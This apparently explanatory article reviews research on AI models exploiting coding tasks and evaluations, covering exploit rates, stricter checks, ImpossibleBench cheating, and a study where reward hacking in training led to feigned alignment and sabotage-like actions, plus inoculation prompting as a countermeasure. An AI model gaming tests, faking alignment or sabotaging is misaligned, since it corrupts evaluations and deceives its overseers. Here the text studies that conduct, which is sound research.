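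Exploit rates also rose when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains. Part of the rise is expected because a chain counts as exploitative if the model exploits any task in it. With a constant 2 per cent chance per task, a chain of five would contain an exploit about 10 per cent of the time. This doesn't explain the sharp rise at length five. Thaman points out that the fifth task is the first whose result the model can't check, so honest work may have looked less certain to succeed.

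Stricter checks and less access to files reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 per cent). All three explanations predict fewer exploits when there are fewer opportunities. The steady success rate shows that the models could usually have completed the tasks without exploits.

In models that showed their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. The models could have believed that the task only required an acceptable file. But a model can also produce a plausible reason for a habitual action, so the justifications are weak evidence about what caused the exploits.

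Models use exploits much more often when they cannot complete a task honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, used coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and found that leading models often cheated and that stronger ones generally did so more. Cheating still distorts measurements of 2026 models, because an evaluation that doesn't detect a successful exploit counts it as a solved task. Roth and colleagues found average exploit rates of 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 20.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

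### Permission to use an exploit in training

Rewarding an exploit during training may also change a model's other behaviour. Thaman cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned exploits during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In some later evaluations, the model also pretended to share its trainers' aims and took actions resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects.

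One way to limit such spread is inoculation prompting, which means using a training prompt that requests the unwanted behaviour or declares it acceptable. Anthropic reviews this method in a post on its Alignment Science Blog, citing work by Tan and colleagues in which it prevented narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour, and work by Azarbal and colleagues in which it reduced exploits when applied during reinforcement learning.

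Permission seems to change what an exploit implies about the task and the character the model should play. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability of playing a dishonest character. That character uses the exploit 90 per cent of the time, with or without permission, while an honest one uses it 2 per cent of the time without permission and 80 per cent with it. One exploit without permission raises the probability of the dishonest character to 31 per cent, while one with permission leaves it at about 1 per cent.

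However, training changes the weights, so this is only analogous to in-context inference. The method could also work because the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, which leaves less for training to change. Or the model might learn to use the exploit only when the permission is present, without inferring anything about its character.

If the prompt works by leaving training less to change, prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly should protect better. Anthropic found a noisy correlation of this kind. It also found that the protection sometimes weakened after more passes through the same training data. This weakening counts against the belief explanation in its simple form, because an ideal Bayesian learns nothing from seeing the same example again. A network's weights, however, keep changing with repeated passes.
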